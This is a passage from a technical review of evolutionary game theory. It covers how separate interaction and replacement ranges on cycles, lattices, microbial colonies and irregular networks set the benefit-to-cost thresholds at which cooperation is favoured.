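Without mutation, cooperators on this cycle become the majority at the same cost, 0.492, for all three selection strengths, so the reference value of 2.8% does not mean that strong selection lowers the threshold. But c = 1/2 is slightly above that threshold, and a slight disadvantage matters more under stronger selection. Mutation probably accounts for the difference between the simulated and predicted shares at ω = 1 and ω = 5, since it keeps reintroducing cooperators into populations of defectors.

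### How much the calibration corrects

The procedure assumes that population size and mutation distort every pair of exponents in the same way. Allen and Nowak's theorem for nonzero mutation rates allows a test of this assumption under weak selection. Their mutants take a random type, so their mutation rate is twice that of Bahk and colleagues. The table below shows the calculation for 128 individuals. Its last column gives the cost at which the predicted share of cooperators equals the predicted reference, 0.4955.

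| α | β | Conjectured formula | Exact, no mutation | Exact, with mutation | Calibrated, with mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Infinite | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.469 | 0.500 |
| 2 | Infinite | 0.307 | 0.296 | 0.269 | 0.299 |
| Infinite | 2 | 0.307 | 0.296 | 0.293 | 0.304 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.204 | 0.191 | 0.189 | 0.199 |

The calibration works well, leaving an error of at most 0.008 in these examples. Without it, the simulations would have put the threshold for α = 2 and infinite β near 0.27, and the formula would have looked wrong by more than a tenth. The first row agrees exactly because the calibration uses that case as its standard, so it is not evidence for the formula.

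At ω = 0.02, Bahk and colleagues tested four combinations: infinite β, equal exponents, infinite α, and α = 2β. Only the last two tested the conjecture independently, because they had not been used to form it. The estimates for α = 2β were precise enough to rule out the simpler expression 1/(2ζ_n(β)), which does not depend on the range of the game. On an infinite cycle with α = 4 and β = 2, that expression gives 0.304 instead of 0.286.

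### Does the formula survive strong selection?

At selection strength ω = 1, the estimates for infinite α, α = 2β and equal exponents all followed the formula closely. At ω = 5, deviations were visible, though Bahk and colleagues describe the overall agreement as "remarkable". They conclude that the threshold hardly depends on selection strength up to about ω = 5.

These simulations are more informative than those at ω = 0.02, because no theorem covers strong selection with finite β. They are less direct than the conclusion suggests, however, because the estimated threshold at ω = 5 is the cost at which cooperators make up 2.8% of the population, as they do on the nearest-neighbour cycle at c = 1/2. Long-range kernels reach that share near the costs given by the formula, but this doesn't show that cooperators are in the majority just below those costs.

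The difference between the calibrated threshold and a true majority would hardly matter if the share rose steeply enough as the cost fell. On the nearest-neighbour cycle without mutation, lowering the cost by less than 0.006 raises the share from 2.8% to 50% at ω = 5. Mutation makes the rise more gradual by an amount that depends on the kernels, so the difference could vary between pairs of exponents.

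With a single population size and mutation rate, the visible deviations at ω = 5 could come from either the formula or the calibration. Simulations at several population sizes and mutation rates would settle which. If the cost at which cooperators reach 50% approached the formula's value as the population grew and mutation became rarer, the conjecture would hold under strong selection in the sense its statement requires. For ω = 1, a large error in the formula is unlikely because the results agree with it across three combinations of exponents.

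### Why the threshold is symmetric and abundance is not

Exchanging α and β leaves the threshold formula unchanged. Bahk and colleagues called this symmetry "nontrivial" because they found that the share of cooperators responded differently to the two exponents.

Swapping the two kernels does not change S, and therefore does not change the threshold. The share of cooperators also depends on how often there is a difference for selection to act on, which is determined only by replacement.

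Under weak selection, the share x settles where the effect of selection balances mutation, which pulls the population towards an even mixture. Let u be the probability that an offspring takes a random type, and let q(n,m) be the chance that individuals n replacement steps and m game steps apart are identical by descent. The balance gives

x − 1/2 = (ω(1 − u)/4u)·{b[q(0,1) − q(2,1)] − c[1 − q(2,0)]}.

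The cost is multiplied by 1 − q(2,0), the chance that individuals two replacement steps apart are not identical by descent. This factor does not depend on the game kernel, so changing α only shifts the line relating x to c up or down, while changing β also changes its slope.

In the simulated population, 1 − q(2,0) is 5.9% when only adjacent individuals replace each other and about 17% when β = 2. At ω = 0.02, raising c by 0.1 therefore lowers the share of cooperators by about 1.5 percentage points with adjacent replacement and about 4.2 with β = 2. Bahk and colleagues also noticed that the share changed more steeply with cost at longer ranges in their simulations with equal exponents.

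A type spreads slowly around a cycle if it can advance only one site at a time. A formula that Altrock and colleagues derive for a population without selection gives an average of about 350,000 updates for a successful takeover of a nearest-neighbour cycle of 128 sites, whereas a takeover of a well-mixed population of the same size takes about 16,000. At a mutation rate of 0.001, about 350 mutations occur during the slower takeover and 16 during the faster one. The nearest-neighbour cycle therefore usually consists of many long blocks, each of a single type, and most contests for a site are between individuals of the same type.

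If mutation were rare enough, this asymmetry would disappear under weak selection. The expression in braces would become u[b(NS − 2) − c(N − 2)], and the share would depend on the two kernels only through S. More frequent mutation makes even the threshold asymmetric, with values of 0.269 and 0.293 for exponents of 2 and infinity.

Débarre, in *Fidelity of parent-offspring transmission and the evolution of social behavior*, reached a related conclusion for any mutation rate. Even on a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the expected share of altruists can depend on more than that number and the population size.

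## Distance kernels in two dimensions and benefits that diffuse

Most populations spread over a surface or through a volume, where far more sites lie within a given distance than on a cycle. The theorem for two different kernels also covers wrapped lattices of any dimension d, so under death-birth (DB) updating and weak selection, the cost threshold in a large population is still the kernel overlap S. The lattice thresholds below are calculated from that theorem, not simulated.

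When neighbours are weighted equally, the threshold depends only on how many there are, so it is 1/6 on both the two-dimensional triangular lattice and the three-dimensional cubic lattice. Bahk and colleagues give a reason to expect spatial reciprocity to weaken as the dimension d rises, which is that the typical number of steps between two individuals grows only as N^(1/d), so a high-dimensional population resembles a well-mixed one. Dimension does matter when range is measured as a distance, because it then determines how many individuals are within reach.

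### Gaussian kernels

Suppose the weights for games and replacement both follow a bell curve, with standard deviations s1 and s2 along each axis, measured in lattice spacings. The variances of a game step and a replacement step add up, so along each axis the chance that the two steps lead back to the start is roughly the height of a bell curve with variance s1² + s2² at its centre. Multiplying over d axes gives

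S ≈ (2π(s1² + s2²))^(−d/2).

The approximation ignores that individuals neither play with nor replace themselves. This causes an error on a square lattice of about 4% when both standard deviations are 1 and well under 0.1% when both are 3.

| s1 and s2 (in either order) | Threshold c/b, large population | Critical b/c, large population | Critical b/c, 10,000 individuals | Population above which the threshold is positive |
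|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0.0088 | 113 | 116 | 226 |
| 3 and 9 | 0.0018 | 566 | 637 | 1,131 |
| 9 and 9 | 0.0010 | 1,018 | 1,278 | 2,036 |

Even when both processes have a standard deviation of only three sites, a cooperator must provide more than 100 times what it gives up. The population must also be large, because the exact threshold is positive only if N exceeds 2/S. For the large-population value to be accurate to within 10%, N must be about ten times that minimum, or roughly 20,000 when both standard deviations are 9.

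The longer of the two ranges has the larger effect on the threshold. If both ranges are initially 9, shortening one to 3 raises the threshold by a factor of 1.8. Restricting games to the four nearest neighbours raises it to 0.00196, almost double its original value, which is the highest it can go while the replacement range stays at 9. Shortening both ranges to 3 raises the threshold to nine times its original value.

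The limit of two depends on the shape of the kernels. If an individual plays equally with everyone inside a disc, and its offspring settle with equal probability anywhere inside another disc around it, S is 1 divided by the number of sites in the larger disc. Shrinking the smaller disc therefore has no effect on S, just as restricting one neighbourhood from eight sites to four had no effect on the square lattice. Exponential kernels are more sharply peaked, and if both kernels are exponential, shortening one can raise the threshold by up to a factor of four.

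### Power laws in d dimensions

Let the game weights fall with distance r as r^(−α) and the replacement weights as r^(−β). In d dimensions, the number of sites at a distance of about r grows as r^(d−1), so their combined game weight before normalisation is proportional to r^(d−1−α). The total over all distances is finite only if α exceeds d.

If α is d or less, every game weight approaches zero as the lattice grows, and so does S, which cannot exceed the largest of them. The same holds for β. A positive threshold in an infinite population (the limit of ever larger wrapped lattices) therefore requires both exponents to exceed d. This condition is also sufficient, because adjacent sites then keep a fixed share of both games and offspring.

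| Both exponents | Threshold, infinite cycle | Threshold, infinite square lattice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.429 | 0.118 |
| Infinite | 0.500 | 0.250 |

As on the cycle, the threshold declines slowly with size at the borderline exponent. If games have an exponent of 2 and offspring settle only on the four nearest sites, the threshold is 0.036 on a lattice of 101 by 101 sites and 0.024 on one of 1,001 by 1,001.

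The comparison with magnets is only partly helpful. Bahk and colleagues note that a line of magnetic atoms behaves like a well-mixed system near its critical temperature if the forces fall off as r^(−a), with a from 1 to 1.5. The cooperation threshold has no such transition at 1.5, and is still 0.088 on an infinite cycle when both exponents equal 1.5.

### Microbes that share what they secrete

For microbes, diffusion determines which cells benefit from which others. Yeast, for example, secretes the enzyme invertase to split sucrose into simpler sugars. In a continuously mixed culture, a cell takes up only about 1% of the sugar it produces this way. Allen, Gore and Nowak (2013), in *Spatial dilemmas of diffusible public goods*, derived the interaction kernel for such products from the movement of the molecules.

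In their model, cells fill the sites of a lattice, and each producer releases one unit of product per unit of time. A molecule near a cell is either used by that cell or moves on to a neighbour, and λ is the rate of movement divided by the rate of use. If s(i) is 1 for producers and 0 for others, the concentration ψ(i) at cell i changes at the rate

dψ(i)/dt = s(i) − ψ(i) − λψ(i) + λ·Σ e(j,i)ψ(j).

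The terms stand for production, use, outflow and inflow. Each molecule follows a random walk. At every cell it visits, including its producer, it has a chance of 1/(1 + λ) of being used, so it takes λ steps on average. Diffusion is much faster than cell division, so the concentrations settle before the next division. The interaction weight between i and j is then the share of i's product that j uses.

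Cell division supplies the replacement kernel and follows the DB rule, with fecundity 1 + bψ − cs. Let φ0 be the share of a producer's output that it uses itself, and φ1 the average share used by a single neighbour, weighted by the chance of replacement. In a large population, selection favours production if

b(φ0 + φ1) > c.

The second share, φ1, is the same quantity as the kernel overlap S. The first share appears because a producer, unlike a player of the donation game, receives some of the benefit it produces. The condition holds at any selection strength on a cycle and in a well-mixed population, and under weak selection on other lattices. Simulations of a 15-by-15 triangular lattice with a cost of 5% of baseline fecundity agreed with the condition.

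In 2019, Allen and colleagues extended the result to less symmetric networks. They also showed that under birth-death (BD) updating, φ1 drops out of the condition and the producer must profit from its own share (bφ0 > c). Their general rule is that benefits count only if they arrive at a distance shorter than the range of competition. Therefore, under DB in a large population, only the shares that go to the producer and its immediate neighbours affect the condition.

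The shares can be calculated exactly. On a long line of cells φ0 is 1/√(1 + 2λ), and on any of these lattices φ1 is ((1 + λ)φ0 − 1)/λ. For λ = 3 the results are:

| Arrangement of cells | φ0 | φ1 | Critical b/c, DB | Critical b/c, BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.378 | 0.171 | 1.82 | 2.65 |
| Square lattice, four neighbours | 0.304 | 0.072 | 2.66 | 3.29 |
| Triangular lattice, six neighbours | 0.293 | 0.058 | 2.85 | 3.41 |
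| Cubic lattice, six neighbours | 0.282 | 0.042 | 3.08 | 3.55 |
| Well mixed | 0.250 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The ratios are far lower than for Gaussian kernels, mostly because of φ0. On the triangular lattice, which resembles a flat colony of round cells, production is both altruistic and favoured only when b/c lies between 2.85 and 3.41. Above 3.41, a producer gains from its own share alone. The triangular and cubic lattices have the same number of neighbours but different thresholds, because a molecule that diffuses away is less likely to return in three dimensions than in two.

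Product can also decay or escape from the colony. Decay leaves fewer molecules to use, but those that survive are used closer to their producer. Decay at d times the rate of use (d is not the dimension here) effectively divides both λ and b by 1 + d. The loss of benefit always outweighs the gain in locality. With λ = 3 on the triangular lattice, decay at the same rate as use raises the critical ratio from 2.85 to 4.04.

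Diffusion and replacement can follow different links. In a colony of rod-shaped bacteria such as *Escherichia coli*, molecules may pass mostly between cells lying side by side, while daughter cells mostly displace the neighbours at their ends. The condition still applies, with φ1 averaged over the neighbours a cell might replace, so this arrangement would make production harder to sustain.

### How far do the products travel?

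Allen, Gore and Nowak estimated λ for yeast from measured uptake rates. A glucose molecule in a dense colony diffuses for about one second before a cell absorbs it, and in that time it travels about 10 micrometres, or roughly three cell lengths, so they set λ to 3. This looks too low, because λ in the model counts the steps of a random walk, and the distance covered grows only as the square root of the number of steps. Travelling three cell lengths therefore takes about nine steps. With λ = 9, the critical ratio on the triangular lattice is 5.6, about twice its value at λ = 3.

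They compared the model with evolution experiments only qualitatively. In 2009, Kümmerli and colleagues found that a more viscous medium favoured the production of siderophores, molecules that scavenge iron, in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. A year later, Le Gac and Doebeli found that viscosity did not affect the evolution of colicin production in *E. coli*. Viscosity restricted cell movement in both experiments, but it slowed the diffusion of the product considerably only in the first. In the model, λ falls in the first case and stays high in the second, which would explain the different outcomes.

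The explanation is plausible, but two experiments with different species and products are a weak test of it, and the model was not fitted to either. In addition, colicin is a toxin that helps its producers by killing competitors, whereas the model was designed for products that directly speed up growth.

Huang, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of cell–cell distance on the ecology and evolution of microbial communities*, report that exchanges of amino acids work over 3 to 25 micrometres. Siderophores and secreted enzymes can act over distances of up to about 100 micrometres, partly because cells can reuse them instead of consuming them. These are the maximum distances at which an effect occurs, so they cannot be used as a standard deviation, but they suggest that enzymes and siderophores are much less favourable cases for cooperation than amino acids, unless producers keep a good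 share for themselves.

Who benefits from a secreted molecule depends on which species can take it up, as well as on distance. In a three-species community described in *Context-dependent siderophore exploitability shapes microbial community structure* (2026), both of the other species could use the siderophore made by *E. coli*. Competitors could not take up another siderophore, pyoverdine, so it deprived them of iron. An interaction kernel based on diffusion alone would treat those competitors as beneficiaries.

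### When cells also compete for food

In the models so far, individuals compete only for sites, and the replacement kernel determines both where offspring settle and who competes with whom. Microbes also compete for nutrients, over a distance that may differ from how far their offspring move. *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model* (Hermsen, 2022) gives altruism, competition and movement separate scales. Individuals move in continuous space and produce offspring at their own location. Their reproduction rate increases with the altruism around them and decreases with the local density of competitors, with both effects weighted by Gaussian kernels.

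In the main simulations, competition reached four times as far as altruism, and individuals moved only about 0.28 times the scale of altruism per generation. Altruism evolved in a population that began without altruists, and the population gathered into dense colonies separated by empty space. Defectors spread inside every colony and eventually destroyed it, but colonies with more altruists divided more often and filled the gaps. In a one-dimensional version that allowed a systematic search, altruism evolved only where colonies could form, which required slow movement and competition over clearly longer distances than altruism.

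This result differs from the Gaussian thresholds, where a longer replacement range always hurts cooperation, because a longer replacement range there also scatters offspring. In Hermsen's model, offspring stay close to their parents however far competition extends. The result therefore fits the pattern on the cycle, where help has to reach places where offspring settle and the losers have to be further away. The mechanism is different, though, because the weak-selection theorem assumes that every site is always occupied, which rules out colonies with gaps between them.

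Whether colonies form also depends on the shape of the kernels. Clifton, Dodson and Cooney (2026), in *Kernel-dependent pattern formation in a population model with nonlocal facilitation and competition*, analysed a one-dimensional equation for population density based on Hermsen's model. If facilitation and competition both have Gaussian kernels, or both have exponential ones, an evenly spread population breaks up into clumps only when competition has the longer range. With kernels that stop abruptly at a fixed distance, clumps can form even when competition has the shorter range, as long as individuals move little. This is because an individual in the gap between two clumps can be within reach of both, and so face more competition than one inside a clump. The equation has no defectors, so it shows when colonies appear but not whether altruism would spread in them.

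Clumping can help or harm cooperators, depending on what causes it. Zhao, Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Pattern Formation in a Spatial Public Goods Dilemma*, modelled cooperators, defectors and a diffusing product. Cooperation tended to increase when patterns formed because defectors spread quickly at random, and to decrease when patterns formed because cooperators moved towards the product.

When a product outlasts its maker, the product and the maker's descendants may drift apart over the generations. Mullon, Peña and Lehmann (2024), in *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite*, showed that selection then favours either altruism or spite, depending on the sign of the spatial correlation between an individual's lineage and the product that came from its patch. In their model, individuals readily evolved to reduce their own fitness to harm others who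 would live only after their death.

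## Strong selection and irregular networks

The exact thresholds for separate interaction and competition neighbourhoods assume weak selection and, in most cases, a network that looks the same from every site. When selection is not weak, almost everything known about separate neighbourhoods comes from simulations. Irregular networks are easier to handle than strong selection, because an exact condition exists for them under weak selection.

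### Unequal radii for playing and learning

Ifti, Killingback and Doebeli (2004), in *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on the spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated a game in which individuals can cooperate to different degrees. Each individual on a 70-by-70 lattice invests an amount I in each game. This lowers its own payoff by 0.7I and raises its partner's by 8(1 − e^(−I)), so each further unit of investment helps the partner less. Individuals update one at a time by copying the investment of the most successful individual within their learning radius, with occasional small mutations. A radius of 1 covers the eight surrounding sites.

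When the radius was the same for games and learning, cooperation survived up to a radius of 4:

| Radius | Neighbours | Final average investment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 24 | Close to 1.05 |
| 3 | 48 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.04 |

The conditions for investment to evolve would be much stricter under weak selection. With death-birth (DB) updating, investment could grow from zero only if the benefit-to-cost ratio of the first small investment exceeded the number of neighbours. That ratio is 8/0.7, or about 11.4, which rules out every radius above 1.

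Unequal interaction and learning radii reduced investment far more. If the two differed by 1 or more, investment fell to zero, whichever was larger. Ifti and colleagues then made the radii fractional by including each site in the next ring with a given probability. With an interaction radius of 2, investment was very small at a learning radius of 1.5 and zero at 1.4.

The kernel overlap S does not predict this collapse. With 24 game partners, S is 1/24 whether individuals learn from all 24 or only from the nearest eight, so under weak selection the smaller learning radius would not hinder cooperation.

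A straight front between cooperators and defectors in the donation game suggests why a shorter learning radius harms cooperation when individuals copy the best. With an interaction radius of 2, a defector at the front has 10 cooperating partners, the cooperator next to it has 14, and the cooperator behind that one has 19. If the learning radius is also 2, the defector can copy the cooperator with 19, and cooperation spreads if 19b − 24c exceeds 10b, or b > 2.7c. If the learning radius is 1, the defector can copy only a cooperator with 14, and b must exceed 6c.

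The same calculation fails when the learning radius is larger than the interaction radius. With an interaction radius of 1, extending the learning radius from 1 to 2 lowers the requirement at a straight front from 4c to 1.6c, yet cooperation collapsed in the simulations. Ifti and colleagues suggest that cooperators then copy high-payoff defectors from outside their interaction neighbourhood. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

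In other runs, the radii also evolved. Each individual started with its own two radii, chosen at random between 1 and 4, and individuals that copied another's investment also copied its radii. By the end, individuals' two radii had moved closer together, and investment remained almost as high as with both radii fixed at 1.

Links among an individual's neighbours matter in this game too, although they do not affect the weak-selection threshold when everyone has the same number of neighbours. Investment disappeared at an average of about 20 neighbours on random networks and about 150 on model social networks, where an individual's neighbours are often linked to one another. Ifti and colleagues attribute the difference to this clustering. However, the number of neighbours also varied more between individuals on the social networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of clustering.

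### Players without fixed sites

De Oliveira and Szolnoki (2021), in *Social dilemmas in off-lattice populations*, dropped the lattice altogether. They scattered players at random over a square with sides of length 1, where each plays with everyone within a distance l_i. The payoffs are those of Nowak and May, with a temptation T for a defector who meets a cooperator. A player compares its total payoff with that of a neighbour of the other type and gives way with probability

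1/(1 + exp(−(Π(neighbour) − Π(own))/K)),

where K is the level of noise. If K is small, the more successful type almost always wins. The losing player disappears, and a copy of the winner appears at a random point within a distance l_b of the winner. The birth range l_b therefore determines how far offspring land from their parents, and the loser's place stays empty.

The simulations started from random positions and types, with 1,000 runs for each setting. As long as l_i was below 0.1, making l_b shorter than l_i hardly changed the average share of cooperators. Making l_b longer reduced cooperation at moderate temptation, where cooperators would otherwise have taken over, because distant births put defectors inside cooperator clusters. At high temptation, where defectors would otherwise have won, it increased cooperation because some cooperators landed in empty space and started their own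 patches.

The second effect is weak evidence about whether cooperators can withstand defectors, because cooperators survive in such a patch only when no defector is within reach. Thinning out the population had a similar effect. With l_i and l_b both at 0.05 and a temptation of about 1.03, cooperators were close to extinction among 7,500 players but dominated among 2,500. If positions are random, a player has about 59 others within reach in the denser population and 20 in the sparser one. Empty space was also essential in Hermsen's model, but there it let groups of altruists divide and spread, while here it mainly isolates the survivors.

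### Playing with nearest neighbours, imitating diagonal ones

The most detailed study of separate neighbourhoods under strong selection is Hauert and Szabó (2025), *Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices*. Individuals play the donation game with their four nearest neighbours on a square lattice and add up the payoffs. A randomly chosen individual then compares its total with the total of one of its four diagonal neighbours and copies that neighbour's type with the probability given by the formula above. There is no mutation.

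If the lattice has an even number of sites along each side and is coloured like a chessboard, nearest neighbours always have opposite colours and diagonal neighbours have the same colour. The two colours form two sublattices. Each player plays only with members of the other sublattice and competes only with members of its own.

Most of the simulations used b = 1 and K = 0.5. An individual whose competitor has earned b more in total then copies it with probability 0.88. In terms of average payoffs and exp(ωΠ), the selection strength ω is 8, which is stronger than in any of the simulations of power-law kernels on the cycle. Lattices had more than 1,000 sites on each side, and the outcome depended on the cost as follows:

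| c/b | b/c | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.0406 | Below 25 | Cooperators die out on both sublattices |
| 0.0074 to 0.0406 | 25 to 135 | Cooperators persist, with equal shares on both sublattices |
| 0.0018 to 0.0074 | 135 to 556 | Cooperators persist, with unequal shares |
| Below 0.0018 | Above 556 | One sublattice usually ends up all cooperators and the other all defectors |

Near the upper limit, the share of cooperators is proportional to the distance from the limit raised to the power 0.58. The same exponent describes the cooperators' extinction when the neighbourhoods are identical. This exponent is typical of directed percolation, a standard model of spreading processes that can die out.

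#### Unequal sublattices

The rules are the same for both sublattices, so their unequal shares of cooperators are a case of spontaneous symmetry breaking. Chance and the starting arrangement determine which sublattice has more cooperators. Hauert and Szabó compared this with an antiferromagnet, a material in which neighbouring atoms tend to point in opposite directions. They found that the difference in shares grows as c/b falls below 0.0074, with the same exponent as in the standard model of magnets.

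In the extreme case, every member of one sublattice cooperates and every member of the other defects. Each cooperator has a payoff of −4c, and each defector has a payoff of 4b. The cooperators still cannot switch, because they copy only members of their own sublattice, who all cooperate. If they interacted and competed with the same neighbours, they would see the defectors' higher payoffs and copy the defectors.

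At costs where cooperators and defectors both survive but the two sublattices have unequal shares of cooperators, the lattice contains four kinds of region: all cooperators, all defectors, and two asymmetric kinds in which cooperators occupy one sublattice and defectors the other. Small regions of defectors appear at random along the borders between the two asymmetric kinds, and those that exceed a critical size spread. Regions of cooperators then invade them, and the asymmetric kinds invade the regions of cooperators. This cycle produces bursts in which cooperation on the more cooperative sublattice crashes and then recovers slowly. As the cost falls, the bursts become rarer but larger. On small lattices, a single burst can permanently eliminate either cooperators or defectors from a sublattice.

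Once one sublattice is uniform, everyone on the other receives the same help, so cooperators there earn exactly 4c less than defectors. Hauert and Szabó argue that this difference is so small that chance decides the outcome, with each type taking over with a probability close to its current share. That can hold only on small lattices or at costs very near zero. At c/b = 0.0018, a defector wins 50.4% of its contests with cooperators. On a sublattice of 500,000 sites, half of a 1,000 by 1,000 lattice, this advantage makes defectors almost certain to take over unless only a couple of hundred remain. On large lattices, the asymmetric end state is therefore more likely to arise when one asymmetric region spreads across the whole lattice, making both sublattices uniform at about the same time.

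Approximations that track only small groups of sites were inaccurate here. One that tracks two-by-two blocks reproduced the sequence of outcomes, but predicted that cooperators go extinct at 0.089 instead of 0.041 and that symmetry breaks at 0.022 instead of 0.0074. Pair approximation, the method used to derive the rule b/c > hg/l, missed some of the outcomes.

#### Comparison with a shared neighbourhood

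Hauert and Szabó also simulated the usual case, in which individuals play with and imitate the same four nearest neighbours. At K = 0.1, cooperators persisted up to c/b = 0.0211, about half the limit of 0.0406 for separate neighbourhoods. The two limits are for different noise levels (K), so they do not show whether separating the neighbourhoods helps. With a shared neighbourhood, the limit rises with noise to a maximum near K = 0.3, then falls, and it approaches zero at both extremes.

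Separating the interaction and competition neighbourhoods does stop spite from persisting. If c is negative, cooperating benefits the cooperator as well as its partner, so a defector harms itself to harm others more. With a shared neighbourhood at K = 0.1, such defectors persisted down to c/b = −0.0688, sometimes as fewer than one individual in 100,000.

#### Why this does not contradict the weak-selection result

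Under weak selection, DB never favours cooperation if the interaction and replacement neighbourhoods share no members. Yet cooperators on Hauert and Szabó's lattice persist at costs up to 4% of the benefit. The two results differ in three ways.

The weak-selection result compares a lone cooperator's chance of taking over with a lone defector's, while the simulations measure whether cooperators survive for a long time. On this lattice, symmetry breaks at about the cost at which half of the whole population cooperates, so cooperators are a minority at nearly all higher costs at which they persist. The two criteria also give different results for the shared neighbourhood. Individuals there compete with their immediate neighbours, as under birth-death (BD) updating, so weak selection never favours cooperation, yet cooperators persist up to c/b = 0.0211.

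The strength of selection matters because offspring never move from one sublattice to the other. If the game has little effect on reproduction, the types on the two sublattices are uncorrelated, and cooperators receive no more help than defectors. Strong selection can make the types correlated. Individuals earn more in regions where everyone on both sublattices cooperates than in regions where everyone defects, so cooperators on both sublattices can expand together into regions of defectors.

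Finally, the replacement network is disconnected. A lone cooperator or defector can take over at most its own sublattice, so its chance of taking over the whole population is zero whatever the benefit. The comparison that defines "favoured" is therefore meaningless. With mutation, the average share of cooperators would be a meaningful criterion. Under weak selection, that share would be below one half at any positive cost, because cooperators would bear the cost without receiving additional help.

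### Coalescence times on irregular networks

When some individuals have more neighbours than others, a single threshold formula based on the number of neighbours no longer works. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, found an exact weak-selection condition for DB on any connected network with weighted links. This condition depends on how long ago pairs of individuals had a common ancestor.

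Tracing two individuals' ancestors backwards gives two random walks, which move from site i to site j with probability p(i,j), the weight of that link divided by the total weight of i's links. The coalescence time τ(i,j) is the average time until the walks meet. It is zero if i and j are the same site, and otherwise

τ(i,j) = 1 + ½·Σ [p(i,k)τ(k,j) + p(j,k)τ(i,k)],

where the sum runs over all sites k. One unit of time passes, and one of the two walks, with equal probability, takes a step. Writing this equation for every pair of sites gives a system of linear equations that a computer can solve.

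Let t(n) be the average coalescence time for the two ends of a walk of n steps, with starting points chosen in proportion to their total link weight. Cooperation is favoured if

b[t(3) − t(1)] > c·t(2).

As on symmetric networks, this condition compares a cooperator with individuals two steps away, who are its competitors under DB. The left-hand side is positive if the cooperator shares a more recent ancestor with its partners, one step away, than with its competitors' partners, three steps away. On symmetric networks, the condition gives the thresholds derived earlier.

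Small changes to an irregular network can have large effects. The critical ratios below are for networks with many leaves, which are individuals linked to a central hub:

| Network | Critical b/c |
|---|---|
| One star (a hub and its leaves) | None |
| Star with its leaves also linked in pairs | 8 |
| Two stars joined at their hubs | 2.5 |
| Many stars, with all hubs linked to one another | 1.5 |

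On a single star, walks of one step and of three steps both connect the hub with a random leaf, so the times t(1) and t(3) are equal and no benefit is large enough for selection to favor cooperation. A separate interaction network would not help, because two replacement steps lead from the hub back to the hub and from a leaf to a random leaf. A cooperator's partners are therefore never more closely related to it, on average, than its competitors' partners are.

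The last network in the table is unusual because its critical ratio is below its average number of neighbours, which is 2. When Allen and colleagues calculated the ratio for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 individuals, 71% could support cooperation at some benefit, and in all of them the critical ratio was above the average number of neighbours. Networks with the same list of how many neighbours each individual has can still have different critical ratios, as some six-site networks do. In simulations of four types of irregular network with 100 individuals, the formula remained accurate at a cost of 2.5% of baseline fitness.

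#### Two irregular networks

The condition extends to separate interaction and replacement networks. Let τ(n,m) now be the average coalescence time for the ends of a walk with n replacement steps followed by m game steps. The critical ratio is

(b/c)* = τ(2,0)/[τ(2,1) − τ(0,1)].

The numerator depends only on the replacement network, and the game network affects only the denominator. On the symmetric networks considered earlier, the numerator is N − 2 and the denominator is NS − 2, so the formula gives the threshold based on kernel overlap. On irregular networks, the threshold also depends on how closely related the shared neighbours are and how many descendants each site leaves.

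The replacement network must be connected, though the interaction network need not be. Hauert and Szabó's lattice has a disconnected replacement network, so ancestral walks that start on different sublattices never meet and their coalescence time is infinite.

Later papers use similar calculations to separate the two processes in other ways. In *Personalised strategy of allocating social goods in structured populations* (2025), individuals choose which neighbours to help, so the network of donations differs from the population network. Cooperation again requires a cooperator's payoff to exceed that of individuals two steps away, and the critical ratio is much lower than when individuals help all their neighbours. *Evolutionary game dynamics for higher-order interactions* (2025) studies games played in groups and derives a separate pairwise replacement network from the number of groups that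 two individuals share. On the four group structures it compares, higher-order interactions have a lower critical ratio than pairwise games or conventional group games.

A lower critical ratio does not make one network better for cooperation in every respect. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) warns that the ratio is only part of the comparison. The formula for a lone cooperator's chance of taking over explains why. With two networks, and ω again as the selection strength, it is

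1/N + (ω/2N)·{b[τ(2,1) − τ(0,1)] − c·τ(2,0)},

plus terms of order ω². Doubling all the coalescence times leaves the critical ratio unchanged but doubles the effect of selection. Two networks can therefore have the same threshold and differ in how much they help cooperators above it.

### Birth-death updating with unequal sites

BD never favours cooperation on symmetric networks without self-interaction, but it can on some irregular ones. Chowdhury (2026), in *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks*, proved that on any network with at least six sites and a path visiting each site once, unequal link weights can make BD favour cooperation at any b/c above 1. The proof assumes weak selection and that individuals play games and replace each other along the same links.

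The mechanism requires sites whose occupants are rarely replaced. Suppose A, B and C are the last three sites on a path, with A at the end, and the link between A and B has weight 1 while the link between B and C has weight 100. All of A's offspring replace B, because A has no other neighbour, but B's offspring replace A only one time in 101 and otherwise replace C. A's type therefore tends to spread to B and C and stay there.

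A six-site path can hold two such groups of three, joined by a weak link. If one group consists of cooperators and the other of defectors, the cooperators each earn about b − c and the defectors about 0, so the cooperators have the advantage whenever b exceeds c. The competition is then between groups, even though only one individual reproduces at each BD step. The critical ratio approaches 1 only as the differences between link weights grow without limit, so the result shows what is possible rather than what happens on a typical network.

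Smaller networks leave less room for separate groups. The lowest critical ratio that any choice of weights can approach is 3/2 on a cycle of five sites, 3 on a cycle of four and 7 on a path of five. These values assume that the first cooperator is equally likely to appear at any site. If it arises by mutation in a newborn, it appears more often at sites whose occupants die often, and the five-site path can no longer favour cooperation. Chowdhury also proved that cooperation never has the advantage when b ≤ c, however strong selection is.

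### Group games on two networks

In a public goods game, each member of a group can contribute c to a common pot. The pot is multiplied by b/c and divided equally among all n members, so each contributor gets back b/n from its own contribution. On a network, each individual usually forms a group with all its neighbours, so two individuals with a common neighbour are in the same group even if they are not linked.

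As Peña and Rochat (2012) point out in *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, this means interaction reaches two steps while imitation usually reaches only one. They therefore compared the usual replacement network with one that links everyone who shares a group. The simulations began with 50% cooperators. Each individual compared its payoff with that of a random replacement neighbour and, if the neighbour had done better, copied it with a probability proportional to the difference. They measured the average share of cooperators after a long initial period, over 1,000 runs.

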